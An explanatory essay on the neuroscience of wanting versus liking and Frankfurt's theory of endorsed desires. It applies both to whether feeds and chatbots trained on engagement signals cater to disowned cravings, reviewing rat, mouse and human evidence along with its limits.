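# Wanting without liking, and AI systems trained on engagement

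## Wanting, liking and endorsing a desire

Wanting a reward and enjoying it are separate processes in the brain, and a person can have one without the other. For example, someone scrolling through short videos in bed at half past midnight may keep going after the videos have stopped being funny, even while wishing they had closed the app at eleven. The company that runs the feed records the ninety minutes of viewing but not the boredom or the regret. Software trained on such records will tend to pick more videos of the same kind.

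Recommender systems (the programs that choose and order what appears in a feed) and some chatbots do learn from records like these. The worry is that they learn to provoke cravings rather than to please or help people. Assessing that worry requires two distinctions, one from psychology and one from philosophy. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, at the University of Michigan, separated wanting a reward from liking it, and Harry Frankfurt separated having a desire from being glad to have it. The midnight scroller gets no pleasure from scrolling and isn't glad to want it, so it is easy to confuse not liking something with not endorsing the desire for it.

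### Wanting, liking and cognitive desire

Liking, technically called hedonic impact, is the pleasure of a reward at the moment of consuming it. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe how sweet tastes make human infants, monkeys and rats lick their lips, while bitter tastes make them gape. Researchers use these expressions to gauge how much an animal likes a taste.

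Wanting, or incentive salience, is the pull of a reward or its cue on attention and action. The brain's mesolimbic dopamine system largely produces it, and extra activity in that system can raise wanting without adding any pleasure. Wanting often comes in short peaks when a cue appears. Robinson and Berridge mention that flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving for most of a long flight, presumably because the cabin signals that no cigarette is coming, but start to crave one toward the end. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, interprets Walter Mischel's marshmallow experiments similarly. Children could have one marshmallow now or two if they waited a few minutes, and they found waiting much harder with a marshmallow in view. Those who managed to wait often turned away or told themselves they were looking at a photograph.

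In everyday speech, "wanting" usually means a cognitive desire, a conscious goal based on what a person believes an outcome is worth. Berridge and Robinson put their technical term in quotation marks to distinguish it from this everyday sense; here "wanting" always has the technical sense, even without the marks. In *The Addict in Us all*, the philosophers Dill and Holton (2014) offer a good test for telling the two apart, which is whether the desire fades when the person changes their mind about the outcome. If someone hopes to buy the new model of a favorite device and the reviews are uniformly dismissive, the desire fades without anyone having to resist it. But a person can still desire another potato chip while knowing that they won't enjoy it and may feel slightly sick afterwards, because that desire never depended on what they believed the chip was worth.

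Wanting, liking and cognitive desire usually occur together. A hungry person decides to eat, the smell from the kitchen adds urgency, and dinner tastes good. But a person can want something more than they like it, and the part of the wanting that liking does not match is excess wanting. Excess wanting can grow through incentive sensitization, a lasting increase in the wanting that cues trigger, with no matching increase in liking. Robinson and Berridge proposed incentive sensitization in 1993 to explain drug addiction. Their theory does not require the pleasure to fade, so a drinker may enjoy alcohol as much as ever and still come to crave it far more.

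### Endorsed desires and disowned cravings

Whether a person is glad to have a desire is a separate question, and the standard source on it is Frankfurt (1971), *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. Frankfurt defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something, such as smoke or go to bed, and a second-order desire as a desire to have some first-order desire. A second-order volition is stricter. It is a desire that a particular first-order desire actually move one to act. In one of his examples, a doctor who treats addicts has a second-order desire without a second-order volition. The doctor would like to feel the addicts' craving in order to understand it, but has no wish to take the drug or to be moved by the craving.

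Frankfurt's best-known example is the unwilling addict, who craves a drug and takes it while wishing that the craving did not move him. Pomona College's course notes on the paper quote Frankfurt's remark that such a man can describe what drives him as "a force other than his own". The midnight scroller is in a milder version of this position. A disowned craving is a desire that moves a person who, on reflection, would rather it did not. An endorsed desire is one that the person, on reflection, wishes to have and to act on.

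Besides the unwilling addict, the paper describes two others. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and endorses the craving. The wanton addict has never considered whether he would rather be free of it, so he neither endorses nor disowns it. Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, observes that the willing and unwilling addicts both lack control over what they do but differ in whether the act expresses who they are. A person's ability to resist a craving therefore doesn't determine whether they endorse it.

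*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) applies Frankfurt's scheme to social media. One of its examples is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and goes to work every day without endorsing the desire that gets her there. Her problem is with a settled plan of life, not a craving triggered by a cue.

Reflection can go wrong too. The Pomona notes ask students to look for a case in which someone would be freer if they acted on a desire they wish they didn't have. Such cases don't seem hard to find. A person brought up to regard all leisure as sloth may disown the desire to watch an hour of television, even though watching it would do them good. Disowning a desire shows what someone thinks of it, and is some evidence, though not proof, that the desire is bad for them.

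Wanting, liking and endorsement can each be present or absent, which gives eight combinations.

| Wanted | Liked | Endorsed | An everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Dinner after a long day's walk |
| Yes | Yes | No | The evening cigarette of a smoker who savors it and wishes to be rid of the habit |
| Yes | No | Yes | Clearing a work inbox: the unread count keeps drawing the person back, the messages are tedious, and the person is glad to be someone who answers them |
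| Yes | No | No | The feed at half past midnight |
| No | Yes | Yes | Playing the piano, for someone who enjoys it once seated and is glad to have played, but whom nothing draws to the keyboard |
| No | Yes | No | Beef broth served by mistake to a vegetarian who lost the craving for meat years ago and finds it delicious |
| No | No | Yes | Filling in a tax return |
| No | No | No | Reading junk mail |

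In the column on endorsement, a person without wanting has no pull to endorse, so "yes" means that they would be glad to feel one and act on it. "No" can mean that the person objects or that they have no view, though the smoker and the scroller both object.

The inbox and the midnight feed both involve wanting without liking, but only the scroller disowns the craving. The smoker also disowns the craving, but enjoys every cigarette. A company that asked its users only "did you enjoy that?" would wrongly flag the inbox and miss the smoker's problem. Looking only at behavior would be worse, since people keep going back to the dinner, the cigarette, the inbox and the feed alike.

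### How software learns from behavior

An engagement signal is a logged behavior, such as a click, viewing time, a further message or a return visit, that a company uses to rank content or train a model. A model here is a program whose internal numbers engineers adjust until its outputs fit many examples. For a feed, the examples are past users' reactions, and the model learns to predict how a user will react to a post. X says in its published description of the For You feed that its model predicts the probability of engagement with each post, and that the post's score is a weighted combination of these predictions. The posts with the highest scores go to the top. Brown reproduces a simplified formula of this type. It multiplies the predicted probability of a like by 1, of a comment by 3 and of a share by 10, adds 4 times the expected viewing time, and subtracts points for probable fake accounts,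 low-quality news and clickbait. With those weights, a 5 percent chance of a share adds as much to the score as a 50 percent chance of a like.

A chatbot writes each reply from scratch, so it has no stock of posts to rank. Companies instead use a second model, called a reward model, that learns to predict how people will rate a reply or what they will do after reading it. Engineers then train the chatbot to write replies that score highly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. One of Meta's models estimates the probability that the user will continue the conversation within ten minutes of a reply. The engineers used that estimate and the predicted chance of a thumbs-up to select replies for the chatbot's next round of training.

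### The argument in five links

The case against training on engagement consists of five linked claims. Any one of them could be false on its own, and how much that would weaken the case depends on which one it is.

1. Wanting and liking can separate. The evidence from animals and from addiction is good, but separation may be unusual in ordinary life. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* describes the two as generally rising and falling together and as coming apart only for particular stimuli and situations, addiction being the most prominent. If short videos and friendly chatbots are not among those, a feed that maximizes wanting also comes close to maximizing pleasure, and most of the worry about joyless scrolling goes away.

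2. Logged behavior tracks wanting more closely than it tracks liking. Brown imagines a user who skips one video and stops for twelve seconds on the next, and lists six things that may have happened. The user may enjoy such videos and hope for more. The video may simply have caught the eye of someone who has no preference, or who thinks this kind of video a waste of time, or who thinks both videos are. The user may have hated it and watched for that reason. Or a spouse had started talking and nobody was watching at all. The log is the same in every case. This link would fail if most such pauses turned out to be enjoyment, and it would also fail if they were mostly noise.

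3. Training selects for what companies log. It does so only as far as nothing else enters the score, and something usually does. The formula above penalizes clickbait, and Brown quotes the researchers who devised it: "no real platform optimizes solely for engagement". Nie and colleagues took their main reward from the rankings of trained annotators, because they found the signals from users noisy, and gave those signals a supporting part. That is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, since the annotators were ranking replies by how engaging they were.

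4. Repeated exposure widens the gap between wanting and liking. This is a claim about what happens to the user over months, and nothing in the way companies select content guarantees it. Even with heroin, Robinson and Berridge report, only 25 to 40 percent of those who try it become addicted. Dill and Holton saw no reason in 2014 to think that surfing the web disturbs the dopamine system as drugs do, though they held that the pull of the web can still defy a person's judgment. Robinson and Berridge now go further and believe that sensitization can develop without any drug in some vulnerable people, on evidence from compulsive gambling, binge eating and compulsive sexual behavior. Their theory was about drugs to begin with, and feeds are a further step again. Should this link fail, a feed could still be full of things people want more than they like, but its users would be no more susceptible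 after five years than in the first week.

5. People disown the excess. Some plainly do. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere (2024)* points to the many users who lament the moral heat of online argument and go on engaging with outrage. But others will shrug at a wasted half hour, as the willing addict would, and a good many have probably never given it a thought. To find out whether engagement signals favor disowned cravings in particular, researchers have to ask people about the specific items they were shown. The answer does not stand or fall with the first link, either. If wanting and liking never separated at all, a feed could still serve its users one savored cigarette after another, and they could still wish that it would stop.

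## How the brain comes to want a reward more without liking it more

In the 1980s most neuroscientists who worked on reward thought that dopamine produced pleasure. Meanwhile, drug researchers were finding that repeated doses of amphetamine or cocaine can make an animal more responsive to the drug, so that the same dose releases more dopamine than before. This effect is called sensitization. If both were right, addicts would enjoy their drugs more over time and could get by on less, but nobody thought addiction looked like that. Robinson and Berridge recall that they, like others, at first saw no connection between sensitization and addiction. They changed their minds after experiments on rats persuaded them that dopamine does not make rewards pleasant.

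### Separating dopamine from pleasure

When a rat presses a lever for sugar, it shows that it wants the sugar, but not whether it likes it. To measure liking separately, researchers infuse the sugar directly into the rat's mouth through a thin tube, so the rat doesn't have to seek or choose it. They film the rat's face in a mirror under a transparent floor and count its reactions in slow-motion playback. They treat tongue protrusions and paw licks as signs of liking, and gapes, chin rubs and flailing forelimbs as signs of disgust.

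Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, used this method on rats with very little dopamine left. In an earlier experiment they had destroyed only 85 percent of it on average, so the remainder might have been enough for pleasure. This time they injected a nerve poison into 28 rats and analyzed the 12 that refused all food until the tests ended. Such rats starve even when food is available, so they were fed by stomach tube. Eight of the 12 had lost more than 98 percent of the dopamine in the neostriatum, a large region involved in movement and motivation. Three had lost more than 99 percent both there and in the nucleus accumbens, the main target of the mesolimbic system. Yet when sugar reached their tongues, the 12 rats made as many liking expressions as undamaged rats, and more for a strong solution than for a weak one.

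Berridge and Robinson tested whether the expressions were only brainstem reflexes that continued after the pleasure had gone. They gave the depleted rats a new, pleasant taste and then made them ill. Afterwards the rats responded to that taste with disgust, as healthy rats do. Rats without a working forebrain do not make this switch, so the forebrain must still have been shaping the depleted rats' expressions.

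Raising dopamine makes animals want a reward more without liking it more. Electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus, which activates dopamine fibers among others, makes rats eat avidly, but their faces show no extra liking and, if anything, more disgust. *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003) describes mice with a tenth of the usual amount of the protein that clears dopamine from the gaps between nerve cells, which left 70 percent more dopamine in those gaps. On a runway with a sweet reward at the end, these mice left the start box sooner than ordinary mice, paused less and headed more directly for the reward. When sugar was placed on their tongues, they showed no more facial expressions of liking than ordinary mice did.

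Pleasure depends on other chemicals and on much smaller patches of tissue. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* describes an opioid "hotspot" of about one cubic millimeter in the rat's nucleus accumbens. Injecting an opioid there roughly triples the liking expressions that sugar produces, while injecting the same drug in a neighboring "coldspot" reduces them. The rats eat more wherever in the area it is injected, so greater appetite is poor evidence of greater pleasure. Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, mapped another hotspot in a part of the brain that receives signals from the nose, and Marinescu, Kamal and colleagues (2026), in *The nucleus accumbens shell regulates hedonic feeding via a rostral hotspot*, reported one in mice. *Liking, wanting, and the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction*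 (2016) contrasts these small, fragile systems for liking with the large, robust ones for wanting.

Some of this evidence can be interpreted differently. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* (2024) points out that rats on drugs that block one family of dopamine receptors lick sugar water in shorter bursts, as they do when the water is less sweet. This change in licking looks like a loss of pleasure. Defenders of the facial measure answer that licking is voluntary, so a burst may shorten because the rat wants the sugar less. That answer is reasonable, but the evidence from animals then depends heavily on facial expressions, which researchers can use to measure liking only for tastes.

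*Putting desire on a budget* (2012) raises a different objection, that extra dopamine makes animals willing to work harder for a reward without making them value it more. When food takes no effort to get, changing an animal's dopamine does not change which food it prefers. The fast mice in the runway fit this reading as well as Berridge's. The two sides disagree about what wanting is, but neither thinks the extra dopamine made the mice like the sugar more.

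### How a cue acquires its pull

A cue, such as a tone or a metal lever that slides out of a wall, means little to an animal at first. After the cue has come before food often enough, the animal learns that it predicts food. For some animals, the cue also becomes attractive in itself. They run to the lever and sniff and gnaw it, even though the food arrives in a dish elsewhere regardless of what they do. Other animals treat the lever as a signal and go to the dish to wait.

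Psychologists call the first group sign-trackers and the others goal-trackers. Heck, Quertemont and Anselme (2026) report in their review, *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, that both groups learn equally well that the lever predicts food. The lever sets off a surge of dopamine in trained sign-trackers but little or none in goal-trackers. Blocking dopamine receptors disrupts the learning of sign-tracking but leaves goal-tracking intact. An animal can evidently know that food is coming without feeling drawn to the cue that predicts it.

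A cue's pull also depends on the state of the body. Berridge credits this idea to the psychologist Frederick Toates, who proposed in the 1980s that a learned cue interacts with the animal's hunger, thirst and other needs at the moment the animal meets it. The smell of a bakery is harder to ignore before lunch than after, and this change requires no new learning.

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, turned this into arithmetic. They began with the standard formula for the learned value of a cue:

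learned value = r + γV

Here r is the learned value of the reward due immediately, V is the learned value of whatever comes next, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts V for the delay. They then added a factor κ (kappa) for the animal's present state:

wanting = κr + γV

Suppose a cue for a sweet has a learned value of 10 and nothing else follows. If the animal is in the same state as when it learned about the cue, κ is 1 and wanting is 10. If a drug, or a dopamine system that drugs have sensitized, raises κ to 3, wanting is 30 as soon as the cue appears. The learned value is still 10, and so is liking when the animal eats the sweet. The excess wanting is therefore 20.

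The units are arbitrary, and liking does not appear in the equation. It stays at 10 because the facial experiments found that drugs acting on dopamine don't change it, but some other changes of state do. Hunger raises κ for food and also makes the food taste better, so wanting and liking both increase. A full stomach brings κ below 1. Each appetite has its own κ, which is how Zhang and colleagues explain why people addicted to cocaine mostly crave cocaine and binge eaters mostly crave food. They allow for some spillover, as when a person addicted to one thing also starts gambling.

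If a cue predicts something unpleasant, its learned value is negative, and multiplying that value by a larger κ only makes the cue more repellent. For cases in which the sign flips, Zhang and colleagues add the logarithm of κ to r instead. In one of their simulations, the learned value is −1.3 and κ rises to 5. Multiplying would give −6.5, but adding the natural logarithm of 5, about 1.6, gives 0.3, and the cue becomes mildly attractive. Because they choose between the two versions according to whether the sign changes, the model can describe such a reversal but can't predict which cues will undergo one.

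### Wanting and prediction error

The best-known alternative account treats dopamine as a teaching signal that carries a reward prediction error, the gap between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. Formally, the error is r + γV, the reward received plus the discounted value of what the animal expects next, minus the value it had assigned to the cue. After each trial, the animal adjusts the cue's value slightly to reduce the gap. Wolfram Schultz's recordings from monkeys fit this account well. At first, dopamine neurons fired when a monkey received a tasty liquid. After training, they fired at the light that predicted the liquid and stopped responding to the liquid itself. Other theorists then proposed that incentive salience is simply the stored value this process builds up.

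When κ is 1, Zhang and colleagues' formula gives the same result as the stored value. The predictions differ if the animal's state changes between learning and testing. A stored value changes only through fresh experience of the reward, so on that account a newly drugged rat should react to a cue exactly as before until it has tasted the reward again. Under the formula, the rat should react differently the first time it meets the cue after being drugged.

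To test this, the researchers used experiments in which rats learned that one cue led to a second cue, which led to sugar. A change in κ should affect only the second cue's value, because κ multiplies only the reward immediately ahead. With a sugar value of 10 and a γ of 0.9, raising κ from 1 to 3 leaves the first cue at 9 but raises the second from 10 to 30. The researchers recorded from the ventral pallidum, a region that passes on signals from the nucleus accumbens. Normally its neurons fired most at the first cue, as expected if they signal prediction error. After a course of amphetamine and a month's rest, or a dose on the day of recording, the balance shifted toward the second cue. The shift appeared on the first presentations, and the response to the sugar itself did not change. This reading assumes that the rats want the second cue most. Their behavior gives some support for that,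 since they poked their noses into the sugar dish far more often during the second cue.

A more sophisticated learner might work out the new value of a reward by thinking ahead, without tasting it. Zhang and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, because the extra wanting disappeared when the cue did. In a related experiment, rats with amphetamine in the nucleus accumbens pressed a lever faster while a sugar cue was on, for about 30 seconds, and returned to their usual rate when it went off. If they had calculated that sugar was now worth more, they would have had no reason to slow down.

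The two accounts may be compatible. Heck and colleagues describe newer models in which prediction errors carried by dopamine first give a cue its incentive salience, and sign-trackers rely on this kind of learning more than goal-trackers do. These models still need something like κ to explain a change that comes before any new learning.

### A hated cue that became attractive at once

*Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) gives a striking demonstration of such a change. (This is Mike Robinson, not Berridge's co-author on the addiction theory.) They taught 12 rats that a metal lever and a sound meant salt water, three times as salty as the sea, would be squirted into their mouths. A lever on the opposite wall meant sugar, and another lever meant nothing. The rats soon learned to turn away when the salt lever appeared, and some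 pressed themselves against the far wall.

After at least 50 such pairings, the experimenters injected the rats overnight with drugs that mimic a severe salt shortage, a state new to all of them. The next day the experimenters presented the levers without any salt water. The rats went straight to the salt lever the first time it appeared, then sniffed and gnawed it. They pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, although that salt water had always tasted disgusting to them. Their behavior toward the sugar lever did not change, and they went on ignoring the lever that meant nothing. Some days later, when their sodium was back to normal, the salt lever attracted them much less.

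Learning from past rewards cannot explain this, since there had been none. It also seems unlikely that the rats worked out the benefits of salt. In some earlier experiments, rats in their first salt shortage did not take actions that would have got them salt until they had tasted it again. The researchers think the lever made the difference, because it was a specific object that the salt shortage could make attractive.

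The salt experiment is good evidence that a bodily state can change how strongly a cue attracts an animal without new learning, but it is weaker evidence that wanting can rise alone. More than 80 percent of the rats made liking expressions at the salt lever, and they liked the salt water when the experimenters gave it to them. The experiment also does not show that dopamine caused the change, because the experimenters altered the rats' salt balance and did not manipulate dopamine directly. Heck and colleagues nevertheless cite it as a case of raised dopamine turning a hated cue into a wanted one. In separate rats, the experimenters found that the lever and the salt shortage together increased a marker of nerve activity throughout the reward system, including the area that contains dopamine neurons. But in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019), blocking dopamine receptors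 in the nucleus accumbens had no effect on salt appetite. The amphetamine experiments and the mutant mice are better evidence that dopamine can raise wanting without changing liking.

### When the change lasts

A salt shortage passes in a few days, but sensitization to a drug can last for years. In 1993, Terry Robinson and Berridge combined three findings: repeated, intermittent drug use makes the mesolimbic system more reactive in susceptible individuals; this sensitization persists for months or years after the last dose, in both rats and people; and the dopamine this system releases drives wanting, not liking. These findings imply that drug cues will make such a person want the drug more and more, whether or not it becomes more enjoyable. In the kappa model, this is a lasting increase in κ for that drug's cues.

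The system overreacts when a cue or a vivid thought of the drug appears, rather than staying overactive all the time. The reaction is stronger under stress or excitement. A sensitized animal may show no sign of sensitization in a place it has never associated with the drug.

Critics of Robinson and Berridge said that rats with free access to cocaine for six or more hours a day did not become sensitized. Later experiments tested such rats 30 days after the cocaine stopped and found sensitization, which tolerance had been hiding. Sensitization was strongest in rats that took the drug in short binges with pauses in between, which is closer to how most people use drugs.

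An animal can come to want something it does not like at all. In one experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, researchers stimulated the amygdala, a region that helps to focus motivation on a target, whenever rats met a rod that gave mild electric shocks. Ordinary rats touch such a rod once or twice and then keep away. The stimulated rats kept returning to it, even climbing over a barrier to reach it, though the shocks remained unpleasant. Producing this effect took direct stimulation of the brain, and Robinson and Berridge expect wanting of this kind in only a few extreme cases of human addiction.

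Most people who take drugs never reach this point. Fewer than 4 percent of people prescribed opioids for pain develop problematic use, and many who abuse drugs in their twenties stop without help by their thirties or forties. Susceptibility to sensitization varies with genes, sex, hormones and past stress or trauma. In rats, it is also associated with sign-tracking. According to Heck and colleagues, sign-trackers are more likely than goal-trackers to choose a drug over food and to relapse when a drug cue reappears. However, these differences largely disappear once both kinds of rat have had cocaine in intermittent binges.

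### Other explanations of addiction

The older explanation is that people start taking drugs for pleasure and keep taking them to avoid withdrawal. Opponent-process theory offers a mechanism, in which a drug sets off a pleasant process and the brain restores balance with an unpleasant one. With repeated use, the unpleasant process grows stronger and lasts longer, until the person needs the drug to feel normal. Robinson and Berridge accept that many people take drugs for relief. But they argue that if relief were the main motive, addiction would end when withdrawal did, and people often relapse months after detoxification. Cocaine is also highly addictive, even though withdrawal from it is fairly mild.

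They also dispute the meaning of one of the theory's main pieces of evidence. The stress chemical CRF is supposed to produce the distress of withdrawal, but food can trigger its release too, and rats will seek out stimulation of CRF in some brain areas. CRF may sometimes raise wanting without any distress.

Habit theories compare drug use to lighting a cigarette without noticing. In the laboratory, researchers usually call an action a habit if the animal keeps performing it after the reward has lost its value. Robinson and Berridge reply that strong wanting would also keep an animal going, so the test cannot distinguish wanting from habit. Ordinary habits take over when attention wanders, but people rarely describe cravings that way. Habits are also rigid, while someone who has to find money and a dealer every day must constantly solve new problems. Some habit theorists now say that addictive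 habits have a special "Must Do!" quality. This is a large concession, because the urgency then needs its own explanation, and intense wanting is an obvious candidate.

Impaired self-control and increased wanting can both contribute to addiction. In *The psychology and neurobiology of addiction*, Robinson and Berridge (2000) acknowledged that drugs may damage judgment while they increase wanting. They regard the urge as the primary problem because without it there would be little to restrain. Behavior alone can't show which is the main problem, because a strong urge with ordinary restraint can produce the same relapse as an ordinary urge with weak restraint.

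More recently, researchers have disagreed about whether one theory can cover every drug. *Opposite environmental gating of the experienced utility ('liking') and decision utility ('wanting')* (2019) reviews evidence that both rats and people value heroin and cocaine differently depending on the setting, and concludes that no single mechanism can account for both drugs. Some researchers go further and argue that opioid use doesn't require the dopamine system. In *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* (2026), Robinson and Berridge maintain that their theory does extend to opioids. They had pointed out in their thirty-year review that opioids also cause sensitization, and that they raise dopamine indirectly by quieting cells that inhibit dopamine neurons. This supports a shared mechanism but doesn't explain why the setting affects the two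 drugs in opposite ways.

### Uncertain rewards

Sensitization may not need a drug, so it could be relevant to feeds and chatbots. The best evidence for this from animals comes from unpredictable rewards. Rats are more strongly drawn to a lever that brings food half the time than to one that brings it every time. Heck and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats that began with highly uncertain rewards kept responding more vigorously to cues even after the rewards had become more predictable. Robinson and Berridge add that a period of uncertain food rewards makes rats react more strongly to amphetamine later, much as earlier doses of the drug would.

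The kappa model does not predict any of this. A reward worth 10 that arrives half the time has a learned value of 5. For its cue to attract more than the cue for a reliable reward of the same size, κ would have to be above 2, and nothing in the model explains why uncertainty should raise κ. Heck and colleagues make a similar objection to incentive-salience theory in general. They add that animals given a choice almost never prefer the uncertain reward, so uncertainty itself does not seem appealing.

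An unreliable cue could make an animal want a reward more for several reasons. The cue may act as a challenge, releasing stress hormones that mobilize effort and also raise dopamine. It may prompt the animal to explore in search of whatever would make the reward predictable. Or it may keep dopamine high by producing prediction errors that no amount of learning can remove. These explanations can all be true at once, and in each of them an animal could pursue a cue harder without expecting or getting any more pleasure from it.

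Heck and colleagues extend the idea to infinite scrolling, pull-to-refresh screens and notifications that arrive at unpredictable times, all of which deliver rewards irregularly. These schedules resemble the one used with the rats, but the rats' reward was food, and the similarity does not establish that occasional disappointing videos sensitize anyone.

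## How far the distinction holds in people

In people, the best evidence that dopamine drives wanting comes from medicine. Parkinson's disease destroys neurons that produce dopamine, which slows movement and often leaves patients apathetic. Robinson and Berridge report that patients with little interest in food still give sugar and milkshakes normal ratings for liking, although they should enjoy them less if dopamine produced pleasure. Untreated patients are also less likely than other people to abuse drugs or to develop behavioral addictions such as compulsive gambling.

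### Compulsive pursuits in medicated patients

Treatment can change that. Patients take levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, or dopamine agonists, which act directly on dopamine receptors. Some then begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively, often with no psychiatric history. *Parkinson's disease under dopamine replacement therapy as a human framework* (Fleury, Pirondini and colleagues, 2026) reports this in 7.2 percent of patients on levodopa, 14 percent of those on agonists and 17.7 percent of those on both. Robinson and Berridge report up to 45 percent for agonists, but they include strong new urges that do not always become addictions.

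Parkinson's alone can't explain these compulsions, because agonists also cause them in people with restless legs syndrome or fibromyalgia, who have not lost their dopamine neurons. The compulsions are less common in restless legs syndrome than in Parkinson's, though, so Parkinson's probably adds to the risk. Temperament also matters, as Fleury and colleagues note that patients who developed compulsions were already keener on novelty and more sensitive to reward.

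A patient who starts gambling while taking an agonist may enjoy gambling more than before. Better evidence that wanting can increase without liking comes from the 3 to 5 percent of patients who start taking far more of their medication than prescribed. Some visit several neurologists to collect extra prescriptions. According to Robinson and Berridge, these patients do not necessarily like the medication any more than other patients do. Brain scans showed that those who released more dopamine after a dose of levodopa reported wanting the drug more compulsively, but did not report liking it more. Their craving can intensify just after a dose, when relief from withdrawal should have reduced it.

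Pleasure may still help start the compulsions. Some patients swing between euphoria while the medication is working and low spirits as it wears off. Fleury and colleagues report that in the only prospective study so far, patients with these swings were more likely to develop compulsions, and the euphoria predicted them better than the low spirits did. They also caution that the scanning studies are small, and that researchers still disagree about whether the dopamine response grows with repeated doses, as sensitization requires. The evidence from Parkinson's is therefore strong that dopamine can drive compulsive pursuit, but weaker that pleasure plays no part in it.

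### Lowering dopamine for a few hours

Experimenters can also temporarily reduce dopamine's effects, either by giving a drug that blocks its receptors or, as *Dopamine in the Brain* (2015) describes, by depriving the body of phenylalanine and tyrosine, the amino acids from which it makes dopamine. According to *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), people in these experiments reported wanting less food, cocaine or heroin, but they liked what they got as much as before. In a 1997 study that Robinson and Berridge cite, even a high dose of a dopamine blocker did not stop amphetamine from making healthy volunteers euphoric.

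Two later placebo-controlled trials complicate this. Korb, Götzendorfer and colleagues (2020), in *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption*, tried to copy the animal experiments as closely as possible. They gave 131 healthy volunteers amisulpride, which blocks dopamine receptors, naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors, or a placebo. In each round, the volunteers learned whether the reward on offer was chocolate milk or a gentle stroke on the forearm. They rated how much they wanted it, squeezed a handgrip to improve their chance of getting it, received a reward and rated how much they liked it. Electrodes recorded activity in the muscles used for smiling and frowning.

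Volunteers on amisulpride squeezed less hard for the milk than those on the placebo, averaging 75 against 80 on a scale set by their own maximum grip, but about as hard for the stroking. Yet their ratings of wanting did not fall for either reward, and a statistical model that left out the drugs predicted the ratings better than one that included them. Ratings of liking did not change either. While the volunteers were drinking the milk or being stroked, only naltrexone seemed to weaken their smiles at the rewards they liked, and that effect was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

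Soutschek, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Opioid antagonism modulates wanting-related frontostriatal connectivity*, gave the same two drugs or a placebo to 116 volunteers, who rated everyday items such as batteries and candles. Average wanting was 4.9 out of 10 on both amisulpride and the placebo, with a standardized difference of 0.05. Naltrexone lowered wanting to 4.5, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations, but liking stayed at 5.2. The naltrexone result fits poorly with the theory, which ties opioids to liking as well as wanting. However, participants did not use the items in the scanner, so their liking ratings probably reflect opinions about the items more than pleasure at the time.

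Soutschek and colleagues point out that Korb's trial is one of two in which a dopamine drug changed how hard people worked for a reward but not how much they said they wanted it. Perhaps the drug only made effort seem more burdensome, as critics of the animal experiments have argued. Or perhaps the ratings recorded cognitive desire, which may not depend on dopamine in the same way. The drug may also not have had the intended effect, since amisulpride acts differently at different doses, although adjusting for body weight did not change Soutschek's results. The two trials give reason to doubt that asking people what they want measures wanting, but they don't refute the separation of wanting from liking.

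### Drug users who chose what they could not feel

An experiment with cocaine users gives stronger grounds for that doubt. The users could press one button for an infusion of cocaine and another for salt water. On some days the cocaine dose was so low that it produced no pleasure, no arousal and no detectable change in heart rate or blood pressure. The users said both buttons were worthless and often insisted they had tried each equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a dose of morphine that they believed was a placebo, but did not work for an actual placebo.

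Robinson and Berridge conclude that the users wanted the drugs without consciously desiring them or feeling any pleasure. That interpretation fits the results, but *Measuring anhedonia* (2015) points out that self-reports can't capture unconscious processes, and liking may be partly unconscious too. The users evidently did not need to feel pleasure to pursue a drug, but it is harder to rule out that some unnoticed liking guided their choice.

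People's reports do seem to show a change over longer periods. Robinson and Berridge describe a ten-year study of heavy drinkers. Those who developed alcohol use disorder said they wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high. This is close to what incentive sensitization predicts. A meta-analysis they cite found that a one-unit rise in measures of cues and craving was associated with more than double the odds of later drug use or relapse. Questionnaires can therefore detect something important about wanting, at least when the wanting is strong.

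### The trouble with asking people what they want

According to *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* (2014), incentive salience can be conscious or unconscious and can arise with or without a goal. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which images of happy or angry faces flashed too briefly for people to notice. The images changed how much people wanted a drink afterwards, but the people noticed no change in their feelings.

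This makes an item such as "I want to use it" hard to interpret. A person might agree because they feel a pull, have decided to use the app, or expect to enjoy it. *The Role of Impulsivity and Reward Deficiency in "Liking" and "Wanting"* (File, Bőthe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone recovering from a drinking problem who sincerely does not want a drink at a party but needs a lot of willpower to refuse one. People can also misreport their pleasure. Robinson and Berridge argued in 1993 that someone whose wanting has dropped may conclude that they no longer like the thing.

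Researchers have not agreed on a better method. File and colleagues summarize a systematic review by Pool and colleagues (2016), which covered 84 publications on wanting and liking in people. About 54 percent used physiological measures such as effort or muscle activity, 31 percent examined the brain, 11 percent used behavioral tasks and 5 percent used surveys. File and colleagues suspect that these differences in method explain why the human results contradict one another.

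Wanting can also be measured through behavior, but *Guidelines for assessment of affect-related constructs* (2023) warns that such a measure is of little use when the researcher hopes to explain behavior. If viewing time is the measure of how much someone wants videos, then "people watch because they want to" is true by definition. The guidelines describe simple ratings as an alternative, such as asking how much a person wants to eat an item right now. But amisulpride failed to change ratings of this kind.

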